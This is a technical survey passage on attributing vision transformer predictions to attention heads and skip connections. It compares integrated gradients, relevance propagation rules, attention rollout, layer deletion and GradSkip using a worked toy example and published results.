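In *Insights Into the Inner Workings of Transformer Models for Protein Function Prediction*, Wenzel, Grüner and Strodthoff (2023) vary the network's input embeddings along a straight line from a baseline to the actual example and recompute every layer at each point. Each head's output then follows a curve. The head's score is the integral along that curve of the prediction's gradient with respect to the head's output, multiplied by the change in that output. They chose this path because the input to the skip connection has to vary consistently with the head's output.

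Head A scores 0 under this recipe because its slope is 0 all along the path. Head B's score depends on the baseline. If a blank image supplies 0 and makes A write 0, B's output falls from 3 to 1 along the path, so B scores −2. Completeness holds here for each block together with its skip connection. In block 2, the skip connection's content rises by 3, from 0 to 3. Adding B's score of −2 gives 1, which matches the logit's rise from 3 to 4. The sum of head scores from different blocks need not equal the change in the logit.

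One can also put a switch on every head, turn all the switches up together from α = 0 to α = 1, and let later heads recompute. A's slope is then 2 − 2α and B's is 3 − 2α. Their averages over α are 1 and 2, which are the Shapley values from the previous section.

| What varies along the path | Do later heads recompute? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head's output at a time | Yes | 0 | 1 |
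| All stored head outputs together | No | 2 | 1 |
| A switch on every head together | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| The input, from blank to actual | Yes | 0 | −2 |

All four rows are integrated gradients, so a reader can't know what a head's score means from the method's name alone. Published variants differ in other ways too. Hao and colleagues (2020), whose formula *Greedy-Gnorm* reproduces, scale the attention matrices of one layer together. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes averaging the gradient while the input embeddings vary, then multiplying it by the total change in a unit's output. When the output follows a curve, this product can differ from the exact integral, so completeness is no longer guaranteed.

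With 50 steps, the method takes slightly more compute than removing each head of ViT-Base in turn. It needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes, and a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about 150 forward passes.

### Relevance propagation inside attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and works backwards, dividing the score of each unit among the inputs that produced it. For a linear step y_j = Σ_i W_ji x_i + b_j, the ε-rule gives input i the relevance

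R_i = Σ_j [W_ji x_i / (y_j + ε sign(y_j))] R_j

Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to y_j, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. The constant b_j also receives a share, which is not redistributed to the inputs. A head's score is the total relevance of its outputs z.

In the example, the logit of 4 splits into 1 for the input, 2 for A and 1 for B. B's output is 3 − 2, so its relevance of 1 splits into 3 for the constant and −2 for A. This leaves A with 2 − 2 = 0 and B with 1, the same scores as gradient times activation.

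Attention needs additional rules because it contains a softmax and products of two varying quantities. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use these:

- **Softmax:** an input x_i with output s_i receives x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j), where the relevances in the bracket belong to the softmax's outputs.
- **Products:** each factor receives half. An attention weight A_ij gets Σ_p A_ij v_jp R_ip / (2z_ip + ε), where p runs over the entries of the value vector, and the values get the other half. The same rule splits relevance between queries and keys.
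- **Normalisation:** relevance passes through the division by σ unchanged, which amounts to holding σ constant.

The last rule avoids a problem that *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found in ordinary gradients. Doubling the input of a layer normalisation leaves its output practically unchanged, so the slope in that direction is almost zero. Gradient times input therefore passes back only a fraction ε/(σ² + ε) of the relevance, where ε here is the constant inside the normalisation. This is about a millionth when σ² = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The direct contributions of all terms in the residual stream add up to almost zero, so they can't serve as shares of the logit.

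A simpler option, also from *XAI for Transformers*, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance back through the values. *Head-CRP* does this too. The head keeps its score, but earlier heads get no relevance for influencing its attention. If an early head marks the patches that show a dog, and a late head attends to those patches because of the mark, the early head gets no relevance for drawing attention there. In the example with A and B, A scores 0 if B reads A's output through B's values, but keeps its full 2 if it changes B's output through B's queries or keys.

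For finding important patches, this loss seems to matter little in a standard ViT. Achtibat and colleagues removed patches from 3,200 ImageNet images in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves. ViT-B-16 gave these results:

| Method | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 |
| Values only, γ-rule | 6.06 |
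| Values only, ε-rule | 2.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |

In linear layers, the γ-rule reduces noise by giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. It made far more difference than the query and key paths did. These tests did not remove heads, so they don't check the scores of early heads.

Following more paths doesn't always bring relevance scores closer to the effect of removal. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared relevance scores for words with the effect of removing each word from BERT's input. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for the values-only rule and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25.

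You et al. also showed that the scores from the product rule depend on how a programmer groups the multiplications. For example, when a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 and 3 first, the factors 2, 3 and 4 receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. With either grouping, setting any one factor to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0.

### When relevance explodes

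*Head-CRP* documents a practical failure of the ε-rule on a small ViT with 12 blocks of six heads. The largest relevance value grew about 2,700-fold at block 8 with ε = 10⁻⁶, but less than 1.4-fold per block with ε = 0.1.

The trouble comes from dividing by a sum whose terms nearly cancel. Suppose contributions of 5 and −4.99 add up to 0.01, and this sum carries a relevance of 1. The two inputs then receive about 500 and −499. These still add up to 1, so checking only the total would not reveal the problem. With a stabiliser of ε = 0.1, the inputs receive about 45.5 and −45.4, but the total falls to about 0.09. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) already noted that the stabiliser can absorb or create relevance.

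Published papers confirm the general problem, though not the figure of 2,700. Achtibat and colleagues explain that relevance explodes when a rule assigns some of it to an input that is zero, because the next step back divides by that zero. On a passage about Mount Everest, two older softmax rules gave a language model's tokens relevances with magnitudes up to 10¹⁵, while AttnLRP and the values-only rule kept them between −4 and 4. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) reports that relevance values also explode at skip connections, even though total relevance stays constant, and adds a normalisation step to control them.

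According to the slides, the cause is the MLPs, where many activations are close to zero and biases can cancel the weighted inputs. The slides' treatment of layer normalisation may also contribute. It passes relevance unchanged through the whole operation, including the subtraction of the mean and the learned shift β. An entry can be zero before the normalisation and non-zero after it, so this rule can assign relevance to a zero input, which Achtibat and colleagues warn about. AttnLRP applies the ε-rule to those linear parts and passes relevance unchanged only through the division.

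A second problem in the slides is that the last block always dominates the ranking of heads. They address this by dividing each head's score by the average absolute score in its layer. Michel and colleagues also normalise by layer, but with a different norm. After the division, every layer has the same average absolute score, so the scores no longer reflect differences in importance between layers. Some of the last block's dominance may be real, since the last few layers of CLIP have the largest direct effects.

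The slides recommend gradient times activation instead, because it never divides by an activation. One can also keep the LRP rules and avoid most of the divisions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that one can implement AttnLRP as gradient times input with modified derivatives in the non-linear layers. If a unit's relevance is its activation times a modified gradient, multiplying by the activation cancels the division by y_j in the ε-rule, so the program can skip both operations.

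### Head weights in heat maps

When head scores serve only to combine attention maps into one picture, the connection to the scores above is still close. Treat the attention weights as free variables, multiply each weight by the logit's gradient with respect to it, and add up the products over all pairs of tokens:

Σ_i Σ_j A_ij ∂f/∂A_ij = Σ_i z_i · ∂f/∂z_i

The two sides are equal because z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. A map of attention times gradient therefore divides a head's gradient-times-activation score among pairs of tokens, as long as the map keeps the signs of its entries.

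*GMAR* (2025) scores heads without using the gradients' signs or the attention weights. It takes the L1 or L2 norm of the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to each head's attention, then divides by the total over heads. The resulting weights replace the equal head weights of attention rollout. A head that strongly lowers the logit can therefore count as much as one that raises it, and a head can get a large weight because the logit is sensitive to attention weights that are near zero.

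As written, the algorithm also computes one weight per head number and uses it in every layer. For example, head 3 of the first layer and head 3 of the last layer share a weight, although the numbering is arbitrary and the two heads are unrelated. The weight therefore can't measure the importance of any particular head.

The tests of *GMAR* used a ViT-Large fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet and compared the model's confidence on the full image with its confidence when given only the highlighted parts. The average drop in confidence was 25.78 per cent for plain rollout and 22.13 per cent for the better version of *GMAR*. Grad-CAM did better than *GMAR* on two of the four measures. None of the tests checked whether switching off a highly weighted head changed the prediction.

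*FocusViT* (AISTATS 2026) combines attention with class-specific gradients, weights each head dynamically, and uses a faithfulness test to choose which layers to include in the map. Its "layer-skipping" leaves layers out of the explanation while the network still runs them. This may make the map more faithful to the important pixels, but the prediction can still depend on the heads in the omitted layers. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) also weights heads by gradients, as part of a scheme for dividing relevance that a later section covers.

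### Gradient artefacts in vision transformers

Gradients in ViTs can also contain patterns that come from the architecture. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) shows pixel maps with grid-like marks from the division into patches. In one example, AttnLRP highlighted different features after the image was rotated by 5 degrees and shifted slightly.

They separate the gradient of each layer into two parts. An attention layer computes A(X) X W, where A(X) holds the attention weights, X the tokens and W the value and output matrices. If X changes by a small amount dX, the output changes by

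A(X) dX W + dA X W

where dA is the resulting change in the attention weights. *DAVE* keeps the first part and discards the second, which can magnify tiny changes in the input. For attention this is the same decision as sending relevance only through the values, and it removes the same credit for steering attention. *DAVE* also holds the scales of the normalisations and the gating of the activation functions constant.

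It then averages the result over 50 slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image, after undoing each rotation and shift. In a test of whether the most strongly highlighted point lay on the object, it scored 60.19 per cent on ViT-B and 65.76 per cent on DeiT-III, compared with 58.40 and 53.84 per cent for AttnLRP. On ViT-B, however, an older relevance method placed 80.82 per cent of its map inside the object's bounding box, compared with 78.60 per cent for this method.

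Wróbel and colleagues do not score heads, so it is unclear how much these artefacts distort head rankings. Summing a head's gradients over all tokens may cancel some of the grid pattern. *Head-CRP* includes a version of gradient times activation that averages over 50 noisy copies of the image, but averaging alone may not be enough. In Achtibat and colleagues' patch-removal test on ViT-B-16, the corresponding method for input pixels scored −0.04, no better than a random order. A more direct check would be to score the heads on slightly shifted copies of one image and see whether their ranking holds when the prediction stays the same.

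## Measuring skip connections by removal and by size

Every method so far scores a head and leaves the skip connection around it alone. A skip connection has no output of its own to overwrite, because it only carries a layer's input x forward to join the layer's output f(x) in the sum x + f(x). Papers on the importance of skip connections measure one of three things:

- the effect of cutting the skip, which leaves only f(x)
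- the effect of deleting the layer that the skip bypasses, which leaves only x
- the size of the skipped signal relative to the layer's output, ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector

The example network gives these values:

| Measurement | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the logit from cutting the skip | 1 | 3 |
| Drop in the logit from deleting the head | 0 | 1 |
| Skipped signal divided by the head's output | 0.5 | 3 |

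Cutting the skip connection around block 1 removes the input's contribution of 1. Head B still contributes 1 because it reads only head A's output, so the logit falls from 4 to 3. Cutting the skip connection around block 2 removes s + a = 3 from the final sum, leaving only head B's contribution of 1. The middle row repeats the earlier single-head removals.

In block 1, the head's output is twice the size of the skipped signal, but removing the skip connection affects the logit much more than removing the head does. Calling a skip connection "important" therefore means little without specifying which row the claim refers to.

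### Deleting the layer and keeping the skip

In the best-known experiment on skip connections, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted one module at a time from a trained ResNet and left the skip around it in place. Their main network in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* had 110 layers grouped into 54 such modules and was trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. Deleting a module hardly changed the error, except for modest rises at the few modules that reduce the image's resolution. In VGG, a convolutional network without skips, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance.

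To explain the difference, they expanded the network's equation. With two modules, the output is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

A signal can pass through each module or skip it, so n modules give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one module removes half of these paths. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer removes it. In a ResNet with 54 modules, deleting ten at random leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, about one in a thousand, but the error was still only around 0.2. The error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more modules, and also when they shuffled the order of the modules. They concluded that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble of many shallower networks that do not strongly depend on one another.

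Nearly all of the gradient during training came through short paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. A network trained with only 23 randomly chosen modules active at a time reached an error of 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for normal training.

The claim of independence is weaker than the rest. In the equation above, f₂ receives a sum, and one can divide its output among separate paths only if f₂ is linear. Head B in the example network is linear enough to allow this division. The logit of 4 consists of 1 from the input, 2 directly from A, −2 from A through B, and a constant 3 from B. Deleting A removes two paths whose contributions cancel, so the logit stays at 4 even though B depends heavily on A.

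*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) repeated the deletions on ViTs. Removing attention layers hurt more than removing the same number of MLPs, and removing single layers hurt less than removing whole blocks. When deleting several layers, the researchers always kept the first block. In language models, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely worsened the model's next-word predictions. Veit and colleagues had also found the first layer of ResNets exceptionally important.

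### How much depth a vision transformer can lose

The effect of deleting blocks varies greatly between ViTs. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, deleted blocks from trained classifiers and tested them on ImageNet without retraining. DINOv2-Giant kept 98.4 per cent of its original accuracy after losing ten of its 40 blocks. ViT-Base lost 7 percentage points after one deletion, and its accuracy fell from 80.3 to 3.3 per cent after four. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base, including the same skip connections, but was trained with a different recipe and tolerated about twice as many deletions. Tolerance therefore depends on more than the skip connections.

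Viespoli and Nanni chose what to delete by comparing each layer's input with the state after the layer, x + f(x). The score is

S = 1 − cos(x, x + f(x))

averaged over tokens and 512 images. A score near zero means that the layer hardly turns the vector, which makes it a candidate for deletion. To check the ranking, they deleted the same number of layers at random and trained a new linear classifier on what remained. On ViT-Base and SwinV2, a ViT with windowed attention, random deletion cost 7 to 13 points, while following the ranking cost at most 5. On DINOv2 the two did not differ significantly. Every one of its blocks has a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, so the ranking has little to go on.

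The score is less reliable for comparing different kinds of layer. On DINOv2, it ranks attention layers as the most expendable, but deleting ten of them left 83.7 per cent of the original accuracy, while deleting ten MLPs left 89.5 per cent.

Deleting ten whole blocks did less damage than either, the opposite of the 2021 result. This could be because the attention layer and MLP of a DINOv2 block are adapted to each other, so the MLP's output is unhelpful without the attention layer. But the layers deleted under the three rankings also differ in depth, which could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

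A block can also be redundant because another block does the same work. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, replaced the 12 blocks of a DINOv2 ViT-Base with two blocks, each applied several times in a row, and trained these to reproduce the original's internal states. The two-block copy reached 81.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and a three-block version reached 83.0 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for the original.

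The copy still performs twelve steps, so this result doesn't show that ten blocks were unnecessary. The copy saves weights but not computation. Swapping layers within one phase of the original network preserved accuracy, while swapping them between phases made the model collapse. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) describes a ViT with only one block, applied at every step. In such a network, removing a head removes it at every depth.

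### When the network has not met the change before

Deleting a layer or removing a skip connection can cause the same kind of spoofing as zero-ablating a head, because later layers receive an input unlike those they were trained on.

The problem is worse when a skip connection is cut. Suppose x is three times as long as f(x) and at right angles to it. Then f(x) is about 32 per cent as long as their sum. Without x, the next layer normalisation stretches f(x) to full length, so later layers receive it about 3.2 times as strongly as before. They also lose everything earlier layers wrote except what f passes on. One could instead replace x with its average over many images, as in mean ablation of a head.

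An experiment on another part of the network shows how large such damage can be. In *Rethinking Depth Pruning for Vision Transformers*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed parts of DeiT-Small one at a time. Removing one attention layer usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 per cent. When they removed the activation function from one MLP, so that its first linear layer's output passed unchanged to its second, accuracy in most blocks fell to 0.1 per cent, which is chance level for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

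By that measure, an activation function matters far more than an attention layer. But after ten more epochs of training, networks missing either one had about the same accuracy. Most of the immediate drop came from weights receiving inputs they were not trained on, and the network could easily learn to do without the missing part. Su and colleagues therefore judge layers by accuracy after retraining. This is useful for making a network smaller, but it no longer describes how the original network reached its prediction.

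Some networks are trained with layers missing. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) introduced a method that drops random layers in each training step, leaving only their skips, and uses the full network after training. DeiT's standard recipe includes this method at a rate of 0.1, according to *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021). This may partly explain why DeiT-Base tolerates more deletions than ViT-Base, although the two recipes also differ in training data and augmentation.

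Stochastic depth is neither necessary nor sufficient for tolerance. Veit and colleagues' main networks were trained without it, and adding it made a ResNet only slightly more resilient. *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023) trained DeiT-B with a much higher drop rate of 0.5, which gave 81.4 per cent on ImageNet, and then removed half of its 12 blocks in three ways:

| Blocks removed | Accuracy (%) |
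|---|---|
| Every other block | 72.7 |
| The last six | 52.7 |
| The first six | 0.2 |

Even heavy practice with missing layers did not make the early blocks expendable.

Stochastic depth also changes what the layers learn. Jacobs and colleagues trained ViTs on CIFAR-100 with different drop rates and found that the states after different layers became more alike as the rate rose. Deleting a layer from such a network may therefore have little effect both because the layers are redundant and because the network was trained with layers missing. Neither makes the network more robust to removing a skip connection, because stochastic depth drops layers and always keeps the skips.

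### Training a network without the skip

Training a new network without the skip connection avoids unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) trained several ViTs, each without the skip connections of one block. Performance fell by 4 per cent when that block was in the middle of the network.

Removing a block's skip connections had a more striking effect on the network's internal representations. In an ordinary ViT, early and late layers represent a set of images in similar ways. In the altered networks, the representations before the chosen block had little similarity to those after it. This is good evidence that skip connections cause the similarity, since the blocks on either side still had their skip connections.

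Removing the skips from every block harms the network much more, and the harm depends on which skips are removed. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Always Skip Attention*, trained a small ViT on CIFAR-10. Leaving out all the skips around the MLPs lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent, while leaving out all the skips around attention lowered it by about 22 per cent. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet, the network without attention skips failed to train. The accuracy of ConvMixer, which mixes patches by convolution instead of attention, changed by less than 0.2 per cent without its skips.

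Their explanation uses the condition number of a layer's output, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. A high value means the output is stretched far more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent or makes it unstable. The condition number was around 10⁶ for attention without its skip, and around 10³ for attention with its skip and for MLPs with or without one. They show that in a simplified attention layer without softmax, the output's condition number can grow as the cube of the input's, but adding x back keeps it low.

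If removing skips causes trouble only in training, better initial weights should fix it. In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji, Martens and colleagues (2026) chose initial weights that give attention a good condition number without any skips. ViTs initialized this way trained stably and beat strong ordinary ViTs on dense prediction (labelling every part of an image). *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) cautions that very deep transformers without skips are still hard to train.

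*Should We Skip Diffusion?* (Ji, Martens and Lucey, 2026) applied the idea to a diffusion transformer, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Removing the skips inside its encoder improved both its features and its images, with 12 encoder blocks instead of the 20 in the best ordinary version. The encoder still needed early information at the end, so the outputs of all its blocks were added together there. This gives each block a direct route to the output, as skips also do.

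The 22 per cent loss measured how much one way of training relied on skips, not how much of a prediction passes through them. A ViT trained without skips has different weights and reaches its answers differently, so we can infer little from its accuracy about what a skip contributes in the original network on a particular image.

### Comparing the sizes of the two signals

The size ratio can be computed for each token without intervention or retraining. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, Raghu and colleagues found that the ratio ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖ was high for the class token and lower for the patch tokens in the first half of the network, and the reverse in the second half. The layers thus seem to update mainly the patch tokens first and the class token later. Jacobs and colleagues found the same late change in DINOv2 by measuring direction, which changes sharply for the class token only near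 the end of the network.

Ratios were also much higher in the ViT than in a ResNet, and Raghu and colleagues concluded that most information in a ViT passes through the skips. But a long vector can carry little information. For example, the first skip carries the class token's starting vector, which contains nothing about the image. A high ratio for the class token in early layers partly reflects how little information the token has received so far.

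The ratio of lengths also ignores direction. Suppose the skipped state is (10, 0), the layer adds (0, 1), and the class direction is (0, 1). The skipped state is 10 times as long as the layer's output, but the whole logit comes from the layer. The ratio also does not distinguish adding to the state from erasing part of it. If the state is 3, the ratio is 1.5 whether the layer adds 2 or −2, but the result is 5 in one case and 1 in the other.

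The cosine score has the opposite weakness, since it ignores changes in size. In the last two cases the state keeps its direction, so S is zero and the layer looks like a candidate for deletion, even when it removes two-thirds of the signal.

Depth affects the ratio too. Jacobs and colleagues found that the tokens' vectors grow steadily longer through the network, so a late layer needs a longer output than an early one to get the same ratio. (Some papers turn the fraction over. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* plots the layer's output divided by the skipped signal, so a high value there favours the layer.)

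A few extreme entries can dominate a vector's length. *ClearCLIP* (2024) found that the largest values on the skip path of CLIP's ViT-B/16 are nearly 90 times as large in the last layer as in earlier layers. When it used parts of the last block to divide images into labelled regions, the skipped signal alone scored close to zero, and that signal caused most of the noise in the combined result. The same signal may still be useful for recognizing whole images, which depends on global information.

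The next normalisation's effect on those entries also matters. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) examined this in language models, mainly BERT and GPT-2, in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. For each layer, they mapped how strongly every input token contributes to every output token. They compared the maps before and after the feed-forward layer (another name for the MLP) and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation.

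The feed-forward layers changed the maps noticeably, but much of the change disappeared after the skip and the normalisation. In most layers, the skipped vector was more than twice as long as the feed-forward output, so adding it pulled the map back towards its earlier state. The normalisation then weakened the remaining change. The feed-forward output had very large values in a few entries, where the normalisation's learned weights tended to be small. Leaving out the 1 per cent of entries with the smallest weights reduced the average change from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

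A size ratio taken before the normalisation would include those entries in full and so overstate what the feed-forward layer passes on. It is not known whether the same cancellation occurs in ViTs, which normalise the input to each layer, as GPT-2 does, rather than normalising after each addition, as BERT does. For a ViT, a fairer ratio would compare the lengths of the two signals after applying the next normalisation's scale and learned weights to both.

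### Counting the same contribution twice

The effect of cutting a skip does not belong in the same list as the scores of heads, even if it is measured perfectly. In the example network, cutting the skip around block 2 lowers the logit by 3, which is s + a. Head A's direct share is 2 and head B's is 1, so the scores of A, B and the skip add up to 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, while the logit is 4. The extra 2 is A's output, which is included in both A's score and the skip's.

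Using total effects for the heads does not solve this in general. Here A scores 0 and the sum is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 only because B compensates fully for A. If B always wrote 1, A's total effect would be 2 and the sum would be 6 again.

The overlap grows with depth because each layer's output passes through every later skip. Suppose that in ViT-Base the class token's starting vector and each of the 24 attention and MLP layers contribute 1 to the logit, for a total of 25. The first skip carries 1, the second carries 2, and the last carries 24. If all layer outputs are held fixed and each skip is credited with what it carries, the skips alone receive 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300, twelve times the logit.

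Two kinds of list add up to the logit. The first divides the logit by the source of each part, as the unrolled sum does, and leaves nothing for the skips. The second divides it at a single block, according to whether each part went through the block or around it. At block 2, this gives 3 to the skip and 1 to head B. A backward rule that splits relevance at every skip repeats the second kind of division, each time dividing only the credit that arrived from the layers above.

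## Dividing credit between attention and the skip path

To make a heat map, many methods trace credit for a prediction from the class token back to the image patches, one block at a time. Credit that goes through attention moves to the tokens that the heads attended to, while credit on the skip path stays on the same token, so the split between the two affects which patches are highlighted. At block 2 of the example network, a method has to divide the logit of 4 between head B, which added 1, and the skip connection, which carried 3.

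### Attention rollout and the fixed half

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout, which always divides credit equally. They start from a simplified block that turns the tokens V into V + WV, where W is the attention matrix averaged over heads. This equals (W + I)V, where the identity matrix I links each token only to itself. Each row of W sums to one, and so does each row of I, so they halve the total to make the rows sum to one again:

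A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout multiplies these matrices together across all blocks. The heat map is the class token's row of the product, laid out on the grid of patches.

The weight of one half comes from this renormalisation, not from a measurement. The simplified block leaves out the value and output matrices, which determine what a head adds, so it treats heads as if they passed tokens on unchanged and at full length. It also leaves out the MLPs. Multiplying out the product for a ViT with 12 blocks gives 2¹² = 4,096 paths of equal weight, so credit goes through attention six times on average, whatever the image. Even a block whose heads add nothing sends half of the credit through attention. At block 2 of the example, head B would get a credit of 2, twice what it added.

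Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. In a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural, they compared each word's score with the effect of blanking out that word. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. On a sentiment classifier, the correlations with input gradients were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. These results suggest that it helps to follow attention through all layers, but they don't test the choice to give attention and the skip path half the credit each. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because of rollout's simplifying assumptions.

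Rollout's fixed equal split between attention and the skip path is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a ViT and notes that rollout doesn't depend on which class has the highest logit. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) points out that some variants leave out the identity term, and reports that multiplying small numbers over many layers can shrink the scores to almost nothing. On ViT-Base, a rollout variant that sets negative entries to zero did worse than a random map.

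### Splitting in proportion to size

Relevance propagation splits relevance at a skip connection by the same proportional rule it uses in a linear step. If entry i of a token is x_i + f_i, where x_i came along the skip and f_i from the layer, the skip gets a share x_i / (x_i + f_i) of the entry's relevance R_i, and the layer gets the rest. At block 2 of the example, the skip gets 3 and head B gets 1.

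Both terms of an addition have the same gradient, so gradient times input credits each term in proportion to its value, and a program doesn't need a special rule for skips. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends relevance propagation to ViTs that use attention windows or merge patches, and leaves skip additions to ordinary differentiation.

To stop relevance from exploding when the two terms nearly cancel, Chefer, Gur and Wolf rescale the totals in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Let S and F be the total relevance that the proportional rule gives to the skip and to the layer, and R the relevance that arrived. The rescaled totals are

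- skip: R |S| / (|S| + |F|)
- layer: R |F| / (|S| + |F|)

Neither total can now be negative or exceed R, but the layer's total no longer shows whether the layer raised or lowered the logit. Suppose the skip contributes 5 and a head contributes −1, for a logit of 4. The proportional rule gives the head −1, while the rescaled rule gives it 4 × 1/6, or about 0.67.

Chefer and colleagues then account for the skip a second time. To combine the blocks into a heat map, they use

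Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

where ∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, R is the relevance of those weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. They multiply these matrices over all blocks, as in rollout, but without making the rows sum to one. The skip always has weight 1, so its share depends on how large the attention terms are. If a row's attention terms sum to 1, the skip gets half of the credit. If they sum to 0.1, it gets 91 per cent. Measuring the class score on a scale twice as large would double the gradients and shift credit towards attention, although nothing in the network had changed.

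*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) instead compares absolute values entry by entry. The skip's share of R_i is |x_i| / (|x_i| + |f_i|), and the layer gets the rest. When the skip carries its input unchanged, the paper defines the layer's part as the block's output minus its input. At block 2 this again gives 3 and 1.

### Accounting for how heads transform tokens

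Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, object to giving the skip and the attention weights equal standing, because a head transforms each token before passing it on. Their method, TokenTM, keeps the skip's weight at 1 and multiplies the attention to token j by

w_j = (‖Ẽ_j‖ / ‖E_j‖) × exp(c_j) / Σ_k exp(c_k)

Here E_j is the token before the layer, Ẽ_j is the token after it passes through the head's value and output matrices, and c_j is the cosine of the angle between them. TokenTM otherwise resembles Chefer and colleagues' method. It weights attention by its positive gradients, averages over heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the results across layers. It also gives each MLP a matrix, equal to the identity plus a diagonal matrix of the weights w_j.

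If we treat the example as having a single token, the second factor is 1 and the length ratio at block 2 is 1/3. Before gradient weighting, the skip therefore has a weight of 1 and head B has a weight of 1/3, the same 3 to 1 split as under the proportional rule.

The second factor sums to one over all tokens, so in a ViT with 197 tokens it averages 1/197. This makes the attention terms about 200 times smaller relative to the skip's fixed weight of 1, regardless of the tokens' directions. Wu and colleagues intended the factor to compare tokens with one another, but as written it also shifts most of the credit to the skip path when there are many tokens. Paths through two or more attention layers then add little, and the heat map approaches a plain sum of the single-layer maps.

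The factor is also always positive, so a transformed token gets positive weight even when it points against the original and would erase part of it if added back.

### How GradSkip works

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti et al., July 2026) proposes GradSkip, which scores both the attention heads and the skip path. It needs one forward and one backward pass. For each block l, it stores the patch tokens O^l, the gradients ∇O^l of the class score with respect to them, and the attention maps. It discards the class token.

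GradSkip first rescales the gradients to the same overall size in every block. As written, this step does not affect the heat map, because the scaling factor cancels in every later formula, which either divides by a quantity from the same block or normalises within that block.

Each patch in the last block then receives a starting relevance equal to its share of Σ_k |∇O_ik| |O_ik|, where k runs over the token's entries. Next, GradSkip gives each head two scores. The first measures how much the head attends to tokens with large gradients:

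g_q = Σ_i Σ_j A_q,ij ‖∇O_j‖

where q is the head and A_q,ij is its attention from patch i to patch j. GradSkip sets any score below a quarter of the block's highest to zero and rescales the others to sum to one.

The second score is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, applied to the head's attention weights. With N weights in ascending order a_1, …, a_N, it is

G = 2 Σ_u u a_u / (N Σ_u a_u) − (N + 1) / N

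Four equal weights give a score of 0, while weights of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give 0.75. A high score therefore means most of the attention is on a few pairs of patches. GradSkip rescales these scores to sum to one as well, then averages each head's two scores to get its final weight. Neither score accounts for the head's output.

GradSkip averages the attention maps with these weights, multiplies the attention to each patch by the length of that patch's token, and normalises the rows. The result is a matrix W̃ for moving relevance between patches. (The formula also multiplies each row by a gradient size, which cancels when the rows are normalised.) Two gates decide how much relevance moves:

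β_main = Σ |∇O^l · O^l| / Σ (|∇O^l · O^l| + |∇O^l · O^(l−1)|)

β_skip = 1 − β_main

The products are entry by entry, and the sums run over all patches and entries. Relevance then passes back one block:

R^(l−1) = β_main W̃ᵀ R^l + β_skip R^l

If β_main is 0.6 and a patch has a relevance of 0.1, 0.04 stays on that patch and 0.06 moves to the patches it attended to. After each step, GradSkip rescales the relevance to keep its total constant.

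### What the gates measure

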